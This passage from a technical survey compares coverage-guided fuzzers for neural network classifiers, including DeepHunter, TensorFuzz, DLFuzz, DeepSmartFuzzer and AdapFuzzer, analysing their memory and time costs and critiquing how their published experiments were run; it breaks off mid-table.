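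The criteria need very different amounts of stored data. With CIFAR-100's 40,000 training images, likelihood and distance surprise each need 40,000 vectors of 100 numbers, or 4 million numbers. Mahalanobis surprise needs a centre and a 100 × 100 matrix for each class, or about 1 million numbers. Dispersion needs only the centres, or 10,000 numbers.

Comparing each test with every training image is slow on large datasets. Yuan and colleagues report that distance surprise took over 12 hours to assess one test set on ImageNet, which has about a million training images, while the faster criteria took several minutes. They also ruled out Mahalanobis surprise on ImageNet because it would need 1,000 covariance matrices.

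### How time and memory grow with the network

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the amount of computation each structural criterion needs as the network grows. The table leaves out the forward pass, which takes the same computation for every criterion. *N* is the number of tests, *T* the number of training inputs, *m* the number of neurons, *n*ᵢ the number of neurons in layer *i*, and *e* the number of connections. C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* neurons from *n*, and *P* is the number of paths of *r* neurons.

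| Criterion | Memory | Time (main terms) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | *m* | *Nm* |
| *k*-multisection | (2 + *k*)*m* | *Nkm* + *Tm* |
| Boundary | 3*m* | 2*Nm* + *Tm* |
| Strong activation | 3*m* | *Nm* + *Tm* |
| Top-*k* neurons and patterns | *k* Σ C(*n*ᵢ, *k*) | *N* Σ *n*ᵢ log *n*ᵢ |
| NLC | Σ *n*ᵢ² | *N* Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ + 1)/2 |
| Causality-aware | Σ *n*ᵢ² over the chosen layers | *e* + *N* Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ + 1)/2 over the chosen layers |
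| Sign-sign | *m* + *e* | *N*(*N* − 1)*m*² |
| Combinations of *t* | *N* 2ᵗ Σ C(*n*ᵢ, *t*) | *Nt* Σ C(*n*ᵢ, *t*) |
| Paths of *r* neurons | 2ʳ *P* | *NrP* |

Ren and colleagues classify combinations and paths as exponential and exclude them from their experiments on language models. The computation grows exponentially with the size of the group or the length of the path. For a fixed group size, it grows as a power of the layer's width, so pairs may still be feasible when triples are not. Sign-sign coverage is not exponential, but it is also impractical because the tester has to compare every pair of tests.

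The entry for *k*-multisection coverage includes a factor of *k* that a program can avoid. Vekariya and colleagues used *k* = 1,500 and attribute the criterion's long running time, about 25 times that of latent space class dispersion, to checking all 1,500 sections of each neuron. A program can instead calculate the section directly by subtracting the bottom of the range from the neuron's value, dividing by the width of a section and rounding down. The time per test is then proportional to *m*, as Yuan and colleagues assume.

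For NLC, Ren and colleagues' estimate is more realistic. Yuan and colleagues describe the computation per update as proportional to the number of neurons, *n*, but each update changes the whole covariance matrix, which has *n*² entries.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter language model

Most large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention module, which combines information from different parts of the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each part separately. Ren and colleagues count four sets of outputs per block as neurons: the combined outputs of the attention heads, the projection of those outputs, the outputs of the feed-forward network's inner layer, and the network's final output. They average each neuron's value over the whole text to get one value per neuron.

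The table uses an example model with 7 billion parameters and 32 blocks. Its inner feed-forward layers are 11,008 wide and its other layers are 4,096 wide, so each block has 3 × 4,096 + 11,008 = 23,296 neurons and the model has 745,472. The table's figures are calculated from these widths, not measured, and assume one bit per flag and four bytes per number. The last two rows also assume a latent vector of 4,096 numbers and a task with four classes.

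| Criterion | What the fuzzer stores | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 745,472 flags | 93 kB |
| *k*-multisection, *k* = 1,500 | 1.1 billion flags | 140 MB |
| NLC | 5.5 billion covariances | 22 GB |
| Combinations of two | 11 billion flags | 1.4 GB |
| Combinations of three | 66 trillion flags | 8.2 TB |
| Mahalanobis surprise | 67 million numbers | 270 MB |
| Latent space class dispersion | 16,384 numbers | 66 kB |

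The NLC figure comes from 3 × 4,096² + 11,008² entries per block, or about 172 million, across 32 blocks. The matrices take up 22 GB, more than the model, which occupies about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. Storing only half of each symmetric matrix would halve their size to 11 GB.

Memory is a tighter limit than computation in this example. Updating NLC after one text changes 5.5 billion entries. A forward pass on a text of 128 tokens, the small units into which a language model divides text, takes about 900 billion multiplications and as many additions, roughly one of each per parameter per token. The update therefore adds less than 1% to the arithmetic, but it can still be slow because it moves 22 GB in and out of memory.

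The flags for combinations of two would take less space than NLC's covariances, but for combinations of three, even a single record shared by all the tests would need thousands of gigabytes.

### Saturation and flooding

A signal that fits the compute budget can still be useless for choosing seeds, either because it is so coarse that it soon stops identifying new inputs or because it is so fine that it counts almost every input as new.

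A coverage score is saturated when it is so near its maximum that new inputs no longer raise it. Neuron coverage has one flag per neuron, so a fuzzer can keep at most 52 images on LeNet-1, a digit classifier with 52 neurons. It usually keeps far fewer, because one image sets many flags. A lower threshold makes neuron coverage saturate sooner. In Ren and colleagues' tests of the language model BERT, 5,000 ordinary texts covered all the neurons at a threshold of 0.25, but only 83% at 0.75.

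The highest score a fuzzer can reach may also be far below 100%. When Xie and colleagues used neuron coverage to guide DeepHunter on ResNet-20, an image classifier with 2,570 neurons, coverage stopped rising after 24 batches, at 10.8%. The fuzzer kept no more mutants after that, so every new image was one mutation away from a batch it already had. Xie and colleagues had deliberately kept each mutation mild, and the 24-hour campaign found no failures.

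The opposite problem is flooding, where almost every input counts as new. Top-*k* neuron patterns, another criterion from Ma and colleagues, record which *k* neurons are the most active in each layer and count the different patterns across the whole network. On LeNet-1 with *k* = 1, 10,000 handwritten digits produced only 76 patterns. On VGG-19 and a larger network called ResNet-50, 5,000 ImageNet photographs produced 4,999 patterns. A fuzzer that kept every new pattern on those networks would have kept almost every image, so it would have spent time computing coverage without getting any useful selection.

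Flooding also fills the queue with descendants of a few seeds, so the fuzzer mutates other starting images less often. DeepHunter reduces flooding with the buckets borrowed from AFL. If buckets are one unit wide and a mutant moves neuron A from 3.5 to 3.6, the neuron stays in the same bucket, and the fuzzer discards the mutant unless another neuron enters a new one. The width of the buckets determines how often this happens. In Ma and colleagues' tests on VGG-19, the same 5,000 photographs reached 32.2% of the sections with *k* = 1,000 but only 13.5% of the narrower sections with *k* = 10,000, which leaves many more sections for later inputs to reach.

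Buckets that work on a small network can make the fuzzer keep too many inputs on a large one, because it keeps an input if even one neuron enters a new bucket. Suppose each neuron independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of entering a new bucket on a given test. The chance that at least one of m neurons does so is 1 − 0.9999ᵐ, which is about 3% for LeNet-5 (268 neurons), 71% for a VGG-16 network (12,426) and almost 100% for the language model (745,472). Real neurons vary together, so the true chances would be lower, but the tester may still need wider buckets as the network grows.

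Under Vekariya and colleagues' rule for latent-space criteria, the fuzzer compares each mutant only with its parent, so there is no fixed set of flags that can fill up. But the fuzzer also keeps no record of where other mutants fall in the latent space, so a series of nearly identical images can all qualify if each is slightly further from the training data than the last.

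## Fuzzers for image classifiers and the comparisons their authors ran

A coverage signal determines only which mutants a fuzzer keeps. The fuzzer also has to choose the next seed and how to change it, and the best-known fuzzers for image classifiers differ mainly in these two choices. Most of them appeared between 2017 and 2023 and were usually tested on networks that were small for their time.

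Nearly every new fuzzer was published with an experiment in which it beat older ones, but these experiments rarely measured the number of failures, their variety and the running time together.

### Gradient search in DeepXplore and DLFuzz

DeepXplore (2017) looks for disagreement between several networks that do the same task. It starts from an image that they all label alike and uses gradients to adjust the pixels, aiming to lower one network's confidence in that label while maintaining the others' confidence, and to activate a neuron that no earlier test has covered. *CAGFuzz* (2019) describes the resulting images as lying between the networks' decision boundaries, the borders at which a network's answer changes.

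Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed the need for several networks. Their fuzzer compares a network's answer on a mutated image with the same network's answer on the original, and it changes the pixels to increase this quantity:

(sum of the confidences in the *k* runner-up labels) − (confidence in the original label) + λ × (sum of the activations of *m* chosen neurons)

The first two parts push the image towards a wrong label, the third raises coverage, and λ sets the balance. By default, *k* is 4 and *m* is 10. Suppose the network labels an image as a 6 with a confidence of 0.70, and the confidences of the four runner-up labels add up to 0.28. The first two parts then total −0.42. If a small change to the image lowers the confidence in the 6 to 0.55 and raises the runners-up to 0.42, the total rises to −0.13. The label is still correct, but the fuzzer can use the higher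 total to detect that the image is getting closer to a failure.

DLFuzz gives each starting image its own queue. It moves the image along the gradient up to three times and keeps a mutant if it raises neuron coverage enough and looks almost the same as the original. The required coverage gain shrinks during the campaign because new neurons become harder to cover. DLFuzz works through the starting images one after another, so the descendants of one image cannot crowd out the rest.

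Guo, Jiang and colleagues tested DLFuzz on six networks that DeepXplore had also used, three for handwritten digits and three for ImageNet photographs, with 20 random images for each. DLFuzz found more failures than DeepXplore in every comparison. The smallest gain was 47 failures against 20, and the largest was 89 against 13. Its changes to the images were also 80% to 97% smaller. The researchers inspected all 366 of DLFuzz's failures and found none in which the changes had altered what the image showed.

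The experiment is much weaker evidence about how varied the failures are. If 20 photographs led to 89 failures, each led to more than four on average, and some of those may be near-copies.

The times also need some care. They are seconds per failure:

| Network | Neurons | DeepXplore | DLFuzz | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 52 | 0.71 | 0.56 | −20.6% |
| LeNet-4 | 148 | 0.71 | 0.63 | −10.4% |
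| LeNet-5 | 268 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.1% |
| VGG-16 | 14,888 | 10.47 | 3.45 | −67.0% |
| VGG-19 | 16,168 | 10.47 | 3.66 | −65.0% |
| ResNet50 | 94,056 | 10.47 | 16.70 | +59.4% |

DLFuzz's reported 20.11% reduction in time is the average of the six changes in the last column, and it does not represent any of the large networks well. DLFuzz was about three times as fast as DeepXplore on the two VGG networks but took 59.42% longer on ResNet50, the largest. Guo, Jiang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the time DLFuzz needs to choose target neurons from among 94,056. One network is weak evidence for a trend, but the explanation is plausible and fits the general problem that guidance can take longer as the network being tested grows.

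DeepXplore tests the three networks for each dataset as a group, so its time per failure is the same for all three. Part of DLFuzz's advantage may therefore come from running one network instead of three. A lower time per failure also doesn't mean a shorter campaign. DLFuzz's 89 failures, at 3.45 seconds or more each, took at least 307 seconds, while DeepXplore's 13 took about 136.

### TensorFuzz's test for novelty

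TensorFuzz (2018) mutates its seeds at random and uses no gradients. According to *DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019), TensorFuzz recognises new behaviour by recording the activations of the layer just before the output as a vector and finding the nearest vector from earlier inputs. If the distance is above a threshold, the image counts as new and coverage goes up by one.

The three images in the earlier example of neurons A, B and C show how this differs from neuron coverage. Image 3 produced the vector (5.5, 2.5, 0.5). Its nearest neighbour is image 1, at a distance of 2.24, while image 2 is 4.12 away. With a threshold of 2, the fuzzer would count image 3 as new, although it added nothing to neuron coverage. The fuzzer would discard it if the threshold were 2.5.

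The result therefore depends heavily on the threshold, and a threshold that suits one network can be useless on another. Demir and colleagues found that TensorFuzz's original threshold was so low for their networks that almost every small mutation counted as new. They had to set a separate value for each network, from 3² for a CIFAR-10 classifier to 30² for LeNet-1.

The list of earlier vectors also grows throughout the campaign, so an exact search gets slower. TensorFuzz uses an approximate nearest-neighbour search, which skips most of the comparisons but occasionally misses the true nearest vector.

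TensorFuzz favors recent additions to the queue when choosing its next seed. Traditional fuzzers often do the same because, when a file has just reached a new branch, another small change to the file may reach neighboring branches.

Unlike an ordinary program, a classifier has no series of branches for a fuzzer to follow. If the fuzzer keeps a blurred 6 and selects it more often because it was added recently, the next image it keeps will probably be another version of that 6, which it will then favor for the same reason. Thousands of other starting images remain in the queue during this time.

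Odena and Goodfellow built TensorFuzz to find numerical faults and disagreements between a network and a lower-precision copy. Much of the evidence on how well it finds misclassified inputs comes from researchers who used it as a baseline for their own fuzzers.

### How DeepHunter spreads its mutations

DeepHunter's main rule for choosing seeds works against this concentration. The more often the fuzzer has already mutated a seed, the less likely it is to pick that seed again. If *g* is the number of past mutations, the selection probability is

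*P* = 1 − *g*/γ, but never less than *p*min

The constant γ determines how quickly the probability falls, and the floor *p*min keeps every seed in play. With γ = 20 and *p*min = 0.05, the values are:

| Past mutations, *g* | 1 − *g*/20 | Selection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 30 | −0.50 | 0.05 |

A fresh seed is 20 times as likely to be picked as one mutated 19 times or more. But the fuzzer counts mutations separately for each entry in the queue. Ten new descendants of the same 6 all start at *g* = 0, so the rule does not stop the fuzzer from picking mostly from one large family.

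DeepHunter also limits how much a mutant may differ from its original. If the fuzzer has changed fewer than a fraction α of the pixels, those pixels may take any value. Otherwise, no pixel may change by more than a fraction β of the maximum value, 255. With α = 2% and β = 20%, for example, the fuzzer could change up to 15 pixels of a 28 × 28 digit freely, or all 784 by up to 51 levels each. The first option allows specks of noise, and the second allows changes in brightness or contrast that are easy to notice but should leave the digit readable.

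In a 2019 companion paper, *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xie, Chen and colleagues compared the selection rules directly. They gave the fuzzer 500 correctly classified digits as starting seeds and ran it on LeNet-4 for 2,000 iterations, using neuron coverage as the signal. One of the rules, taken from DeepTest, a 2018 tool for testing self-driving networks, also prefers recent seeds.

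| Rule for choosing the next seed | Failures |
|---|---|
| DeepHunter, based on past mutations | 2,096 |
| DeepHunter, every seed equally likely | 2,030 |
| TensorFuzz, recent seeds | 680 |
| DeepTest, recent seeds | 677 |
| Random testing without coverage | 390 |

Both rules that favour recent seeds found about a third as many failures as the two rules that spread mutations over the queue. Choosing seeds by the formula 1 − *g*/γ found only 3% more failures than giving every seed an equal chance, which could easily be luck.

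The short campaign may explain this. With 2,000 iterations and at least 500 seeds, the fuzzer picked each seed at most four times on average. At γ = 20, four past mutations lower the probability only from 1 to 0.8, so the two rules were still almost the same. A longer campaign would test the formula better.

An iteration took about 0.24 seconds on average, so 2,000 iterations took roughly eight minutes. Results from such a short campaign may not hold for rare kinds of failure that take hours to find. The totals also do not show how many of the 500 digits produced a failure.

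Xie, Chen and colleagues then kept DeepHunter's rule and changed the coverage signal. Neuron coverage led to the most failures, 2,096, followed by top-*k* neuron coverage with 2,032, strong-activation coverage with 1,858, boundary coverage with 1,743 and *k*-multisection coverage with 1,124. Unguided testing found 390 failures, so neuron coverage found 5.4 times as many. But they compared the methods over the same number of iterations, regardless of how long each iteration took. If computing coverage was as slow as Yuan and colleagues found with other researchers' code, the advantage would almost disappear in equal time.

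The ranking of the signals may not hold for other networks either. Neuron coverage ranked first on LeNet-4, but on ResNet-20 it stalled early and led to no failures.

In DeepHunter's main 2019 paper, Xie and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than recency when choosing seeds, both for raising coverage and for finding defects. They report that DeepHunter found more defects, and more diverse ones, than TensorFuzz and DeepTest. They also tested networks compressed to run on phones, counting an answer as a failure if compression had changed it. On one of these networks, MobileNet, DeepHunter found four times as many defects as TensorFuzz when it used criteria for activations outside the normal range.

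### Tree search in DeepSmartFuzzer

DeepHunter and TensorFuzz choose their mutations at random. Demir and colleagues instead treat a series of mutations as moves in a game and look for the best series with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs.

DeepSmartFuzzer divides an image into nine regions. It picks a region, then chooses whether to change that region's contrast, change its brightness or blur it. If each mutation has a single setting, there are 9 × 3 = 27 combinations of region and mutation. A series of four mutations can then be chosen in 27⁴, or about 531,000, ways, which is too many to try for every batch of images.

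The tree search tries the promising ones. Each branch of the tree has a value *v*, the average coverage gain from the series that began with it. At every step, the fuzzer follows the branch with the highest score on

*v* + *e* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of visits to the branch, *N* is the number of visits to the point where it starts, and *e* sets how much the fuzzer favours branches it has rarely tried. Suppose *e* = 1 and the fuzzer has visited a point ten times. It went to branch A nine times, with an average gain of 0.4, and to branch B once, with a gain of 0.1. A scores 0.4 + 0.51 = 0.91 and B scores 0.1 + 1.52 = 1.62, so the fuzzer gives B another try.

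After 25 such explorations, the fuzzer keeps the best first move and continues the search from there, to a depth of at most eight levels. It abandons any series that changes the images beyond DeepHunter's limit. When the search ends, it adds the best mutated batch to the test set if that batch raises coverage. Producing a single batch can therefore take up to 200 explorations, most of which require a forward pass and a coverage calculation.

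The comparison covered LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 and a 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, each with five coverage criteria. Every fuzzer had to produce about 1,000 inputs in batches that raised coverage. The table lists some of the coverage gains, averaged over three runs. For TensorFuzz's nearest-neighbour criterion, the gains are counts of new cases.

| Network and criterion | DeepHunter | TensorFuzz | DeepSmartFuzzer |
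|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, nearest neighbour | 29.0 | 0.3 | 204.7 |
| LeNet-5, nearest neighbour | 19.0 | 1.3 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, nearest neighbour | 16.0 | 0 | 42.3 |
| LeNet-1, *k*-multisection | 2.34% | 1.83% | 2.91% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, *k*-multisection | 0.98% | 0.13% | 1.38% |
| LeNet-4, boundary | 13.15% | 0 | 11.50% |

DeepSmartFuzzer had the largest coverage gain in most cases. But when no mutation raised coverage, its tree search had nothing to learn from and behaved like a random search. This happened with neuron coverage on LeNet-1, where all the fuzzers scored zero.

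Demir and colleagues suggest that DeepSmartFuzzer's lead grows with the complexity of the network, but their figures do not show a clear trend. For *k*-multisection coverage, its gain was 1.24 times DeepHunter's on LeNet-1 and 1.41 times on the CIFAR-10 classifier, but only 1.08 times on LeNet-4. For the nearest-neighbour criterion, its lead shrank from 7.1 times on LeNet-1 to 2.6 times on the CIFAR-10 classifier. These ratios are only a rough guide because the thresholds differed between networks.

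The stopping rule is a bigger problem because it let some fuzzers run longer than others. Each fuzzer had two hours at first. If one had raised coverage but was still short of 1,000 inputs, the researchers could extend its limit to 6, 12 or 24 hours. They did not extend TensorFuzz's limit, because it produces inputs one at a time and could have needed days. In five of the 20 combinations of network and criterion, DeepSmartFuzzer needed the extra time while DeepHunter produced its 1,000 inputs within two hours. A fixed number of inputs favours a fuzzer that searches longer for each one, so the experiment supports the claim that each of DeepSmartFuzzer's inputs adds more coverage, but it can't show that a tester with two hours should choose DeepSmartFuzzer.

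The researchers also compared the three fuzzers only on coverage. They counted failures only for their own fuzzer, on LeNet-1. About 18% of the inputs were failures under *k*-multisection and nearest-neighbour guidance, and about 6% under boundary and strong-activation guidance. It is unknown whether DeepHunter would have found more failures than the others in the same time.

### GradFuzz and the three-way claim

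*GradFuzz* (2023) claims to be the first fuzzer to combine many failures, varied failures and short runs. It criticises existing coverage signals for rewarding any new neuron activity, whether or not it leads towards a wrong answer. It proposes replacing them with gradient vector coverage, which uses gradients, a measure of how a small change would affect the network's result. This is meant to recognise a mutant that has moved closer to a wrong label even though its label has not changed yet.

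The experiments published for DLFuzz, DeepSmartFuzzer and DeepHunter did not measure how many different failures each fuzzer finds in a fixed time. The DLFuzz experiment reported the number of failures and the time per failure, but not how varied the failures were. The DeepSmartFuzzer experiment compared coverage and set no common time limit. DeepHunter came closest, because its developers claimed that it found more defects than TensorFuzz, and more diverse ones, but their published comparison of rules for choosing seeds counted iterations instead of hours.

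GradFuzz's experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have small images and only ten classes, so they don't establish whether it achieves the combination on large networks. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. A fuzzer that finds nearly every pair of correct and wrong labels among ten classes could still miss almost all the pairs among 1,000.

Computing the gradients may be less of an obstacle. The backward pass this requires usually takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a guided test would take roughly three times as long as an unguided one on both small and large networks. To be worth the extra time, it would have to be more than three times as likely to reveal a new kind of failure. That gain in likelihood could change with network size even if the relative time stays the same. GradFuzz's results are therefore evidence for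 small classifiers, and its use on large ones remains a hypothesis. DLFuzz's slowdown on its largest network is a good reason for caution.

### AdapFuzzer and learned mutations

Other researchers blamed the mutations. *FuzzGAN* (2022) argues that tests made by mutation usually lack diversity, and proposes generating tests instead. In *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Li, Wong and colleagues consider random search inefficient and prone to producing many invalid tests. Their fuzzer optimises for many goals at once.

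*AdapFuzzer* (Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve both the choice of seeds and the mutations. Its first component, NFuzzer, builds a varied starting queue of 100 images. For each addition, it draws 20 candidates at random and adds the one whose nearest neighbour in the queue is farthest away. Suppose the queue holds a 6 and a 2, and the choice is between another 6, at distances of 1 and 8 from them, and a 9, at distances of 5 and 6. NFuzzer chooses the 9 because its nearest neighbour is 5 away rather than 1. Filling the queue takes 99,000 distance calculations, which is manageable if the program stores each image's features and reuses them.

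The distances come from a separate image network that the researchers trained on ImageNet to place images of the same class close together. They built two versions, one sensitive to shapes and one to textures.

For mutations, AdapFuzzer trains a generator network, which learns to produce small changes that fool the classifier. A second network tries to tell the altered images from real ones, and this pushes the generator towards realistic results. During the campaign, the fuzzer monitors how varied and how successful the mutants are, and adjusts the generator's goals when either drops too low. It ranks the seeds in its queue by

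(ω₁ × new coverage + ω₂ × new kinds of failure) × e^(−λ × age)

where ω₁, ω₂ and λ are constants. Unlike DeepHunter's rule, this one rewards seeds for what they have produced. It also lowers the priority of old seeds, so it contains some of TensorFuzz's preference for recent ones.

Dan and colleagues first tested the varied queue alone, by giving it to four older fuzzers. The text claims an average of 13 times as many failures as with random queues, and up to 200 times in the best case. The paper's own table has much smaller gains. Across its 24 combinations of fuzzer and network, the texture version found about 1.4 times as many failures on average, and the largest gain was 4.6 times. That would still be useful, especially as the time per failure often fell as well. On VGG-16, for instance, it went from 39.9 to 11.5 seconds for TensorFuzz. (The table's caption describes these as times to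 build the queue, but the text says that varied queues take longer to build, so they are probably times per failure.)

In one combination, DeepHunter on LeNet-5, the texture version lowered neuron coverage from 36.4% to 27.1% but raised the number of failures from 66.4 to 89.1. Dan and colleagues suggest that coverage fell because handwritten digits have too little texture for this version to use.

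The test of the complete fuzzer included FGSM, a simple attack that moves every pixel one step along the gradient and doesn't use coverage. The table gives the average number of failures.

| Fuzzer | LeNet-5 | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 22.9 | 141.1 | 141.1 | 241.1 |
| TensorFuzz | 20.9 | 111.1 | 211.4 | 211.1 |
| DeepHunter | 30.4 | 165.4 | 115.4 | 365.4 |
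| FGSM | 16.4 | 211.3 | 165.2 | 295.2 |
| AdapFuzzer | 50.1 | 20.5 | 465.2 | 742.2 |

AdapFuzzer found the most failures on every network except VGG-16, where its figure of 20.5 was by far the lowest. That figure may be a misprint, but the paper claims a general advantage without explaining it. Judged only by the number of failures, FGSM, a much simpler method, beat all three older fuzzers on VGG-16.

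The results on VGG-19 and ResNet-50 would be the most encouraging in this group for large networks if other researchers could reproduce them. Until then, the paper is weak evidence because of the mismatches between its text and tables. The reported times are also for the varied queue in older fuzzers, so they do not show whether the complete system is fast once the tester has trained its generator.

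### Why the rankings disagree

Three experiments on LeNet-4 compared DeepHunter with TensorFuzz by number of failures, and each produced a different ranking.

| Experiment | DeepHunter | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Xie, Chen and colleagues (2019), 2,000 iterations | 2,096 | 680 |
| Dan and colleagues (2026), random starting queues | 73.6 | 311.9 |
| Dan and colleagues (2026), comparison with AdapFuzzer | 21.4 | 20.6 |

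DeepHunter found three times as many failures as TensorFuzz in the first experiment, about a quarter as many in the second and almost the same number in the third. The results differ partly because the experiments tested different versions of the tools under the same names. In the first, "TensorFuzz" was only TensorFuzz's rule for choosing seeds, running inside DeepHunter with neuron coverage as the signal. Demir and colleagues used TensorFuzz's published code but wrote their own version of DeepHunter because they could not get the original.

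Researchers also know their own fuzzer best and have more reason to tune it. Guo, Jiang and colleagues tried many combinations of settings for DLFuzz before choosing defaults that worked well on many networks. A baseline run with its original settings lacks this tuning, which can matter a lot for settings such as TensorFuzz's threshold. Demir and colleagues did adjust that threshold, but TensorFuzz still found almost nothing within the time limit.

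The stopping rule can also determine which fuzzer wins a comparison. Stopping after a fixed number of iterations favours fuzzers that do a lot of work in each one, while stopping after a fixed number of outputs favours those that search longest for each output. A fixed time limit better matches a tester's situation, but an inefficient implementation can then make a good method score poorly.

Finally, fuzzing is random, so the result of a single campaign may be due to luck. Demir and colleagues ran each set-up three times and published the spread, which is more than most did, but three runs are too few to reach significance in a standard rank test. Even if all three runs of one fuzzer beat all three runs of another, the *p*-value is 0.1, above the usual limit of 0.05, because that outcome and its reverse are two of the 20 possible orderings. With five runs each, the same result would give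 0.008. Dan and colleagues used a fixed seed of 42 for all random operations, which helps others repeat the experiment but does not show how much the results would vary with another seed.

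## A timed comparison of 84 fuzzing set-ups

Vekariya and colleagues' FuzzInsight experiment avoids several of the problems that make published rankings disagree. They ran every combination of seven coverage criteria and three seed rules in the same fuzzer, a modified version of DeepHunter, on one computer with the same iteration limit, and timed the campaigns. The results are good evidence of how long each criterion took in their code, but weaker evidence of how many different failures a tester would find with each one, because the paper gives failure totals for each dataset, not for each set-up.

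### The set-ups

The structural criteria were neuron coverage, *k*-multisection coverage and boundary coverage. The latent-space criteria were likelihood surprise, distance surprise, Mahalanobis surprise and latent space class dispersion. Vekariya and colleagues paired each criterion with three seed rules (TensorFuzz's, DeepHunter's and their own new one), which makes 21 set-ups for each of four datasets.

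| Dataset | Images | Network | Classes | Accuracy | Starting seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 10 | 98.98% | 9,860 |
| SVHN | House numbers | Spatial transformer | 10 | 92.83% | 24,166 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | Spatial transformer | 43 | 99.69% | 12,593 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | VGG-16 | 100 | 74.00% | 7,400 |

A spatial transformer network learns to straighten and crop an image before classifying it. The seeds are all the test images the network classifies correctly, whereas many earlier experiments used a random sample.

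Each campaign ran for 15,000 iterations unless its queue emptied first. The mutations imitated fog, rain, blur, sensor noise and changes in lighting. Vekariya and colleagues dropped DeepHunter's limit on how much pixel values may change, because weather and lighting affect the whole image. Larger changes also make failures easier to produce.

The computer had a 12-core AMD processor, 128 GB of memory and one NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2070 SUPER, a graphics card sold mainly for gaming.

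### Running times

The differences were largest on CIFAR-100. The table converts three of the campaign times into seconds per iteration, assuming that each campaign completed all 15,000 iterations.

| Criterion | Minutes | Seconds per iteration | Relative to class dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent space class dispersion | 126 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neuron coverage | 2,406 | 9.6 | 19 |
| *k*-multisection coverage | 9,354 | 37 | 74 |

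The *k*-multisection campaign took six and a half days. By the break-even rule, *k*-multisection coverage is worth its extra time only if each of its iterations is about 74 times as likely to reveal a new kind of failure as an iteration guided by class dispersion. An iteration guided by neuron coverage would have to be 19 times as likely to do so.

Finding more failures could not produce a gain of that size. In *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025) had already run 15,000-iteration campaigns with the three structural criteria on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB. Each campaign found between 12,868 and 14,476 failures. If each iteration tested one mutant, between 86% and 97% of the mutants were failures, so no other criterion could have found more than about a sixth more. Compared with neuron coverage, *k*-multisection coverage found 9% fewer failures on MNIST, 1% fewer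 on SVHN and 9% more on GTSRB. The failures found with *k*-multisection coverage would therefore have to be vastly more varied to justify the time, and nothing in the later FuzzInsight results suggests that they were.

A comparison at equal iterations also doesn't show how little the slow criteria could do in a short campaign. In the 126 minutes that class dispersion needed on CIFAR-100, a fuzzer using neuron coverage would complete about 786 iterations, and one using *k*-multisection coverage about 202. At one starting image per iteration, the *k*-multisection fuzzer could try at most 2.7% of the 7,400 images.

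However, the factors of 19 and 74 depend on this code as much as on the criteria. Neuron coverage needs only one comparison per neuron, and a modern processor can make the roughly 12,000 comparisons for VGG-16 in well under a millisecond. Even for a batch of several hundred images, the comparisons alone could not take nine seconds. Most of that time probably went on moving the activations or processing them in slow loops.

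Suppose that rewriting the coverage calculations as matrix operations, as Yuan and colleagues did, cut their extra time over class dispersion's 0.5 seconds per iteration by a factor of 100. An iteration would then take about 0.6 seconds with neuron coverage and 0.9 seconds with *k*-multisection coverage. The required gain would fall from 19 to 1.2 for neuron coverage and from 74 to 1.7 for *k*-multisection coverage.

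Vekariya and colleagues argue that better hardware would shorten the campaigns without changing the ranking of the criteria. That is reasonable if the program stays the same, but rewriting the program could speed up the structural criteria far more than class dispersion, which has little overhead left to remove.

How run time grows with network size is more likely to hold in other code. From LeNet-5 to VGG-16, the class-dispersion campaign's time rose from 112 to 126 minutes, while the neuron-coverage campaign's rose thirteenfold, from 184 to 2,406 minutes. Class dispersion uses only the final layer's outputs, 10 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-100, however many layers come before it.

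Averaged over the four datasets, a campaign took 128 minutes with class dispersion, 148 with likelihood surprise and 152 with Mahalanobis surprise. These differences are too small to matter much in practice. On SVHN, likelihood surprise was faster than class dispersion, at 144 minutes against 146. Vekariya and colleagues give single times with no spread between repeated runs, so a gap that small could be chance. Repeating the slow campaigns would have taken a lot of computer time. If *k*-multisection coverage took as long with the other two seed rules, its 12 campaigns alone used about 26 days.

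Distance surprise, which searches for nearest neighbours, was slower than the other latent-space criteria. In the 2025 experiments, Vekariya and colleagues scored test sets on 129 networks. Class dispersion took 2 minutes and 45 seconds on a single processor thread, while distance surprise took about 100 minutes even with several threads.

### Equalized Sampling

Where DeepHunter's rule counts mutations separately for each queue entry, the new rule, Equalized Sampling, keeps one count for each family, meaning a starting image and all its descendants:

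1. The fuzzer takes the next seed from the queue.
2. It looks up how many times it has mutated that seed's family.
3. If the count is no higher than 100, it adds one to the count and mutates the seed.
4. If the count is above 100, it skips the seed and moves to the next one.

Suppose the queue contains ten descendants of one image of a 6. The fuzzer has mutated nine of them 101 times in total, and the tenth is new and has never been mutated. The family's total mutation count is above 100, so the fuzzer skips all ten. DeepHunter's rule would instead give the new descendant the highest possible chance of selection.

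Equalized Sampling had the highest average seed utilisation, 77.58%, compared with 64.61% for DeepHunter's rule and 6.99% for TensorFuzz's. TensorFuzz's rule stayed below 4.1% on SVHN and peaked at 10.3% on CIFAR-100. The table compares the other two rules with the number of iterations available for each starting seed. The two approximate figures are derived from the published averages.

| Dataset | Iterations per starting seed | DeepHunter's rule | Equalized Sampling |
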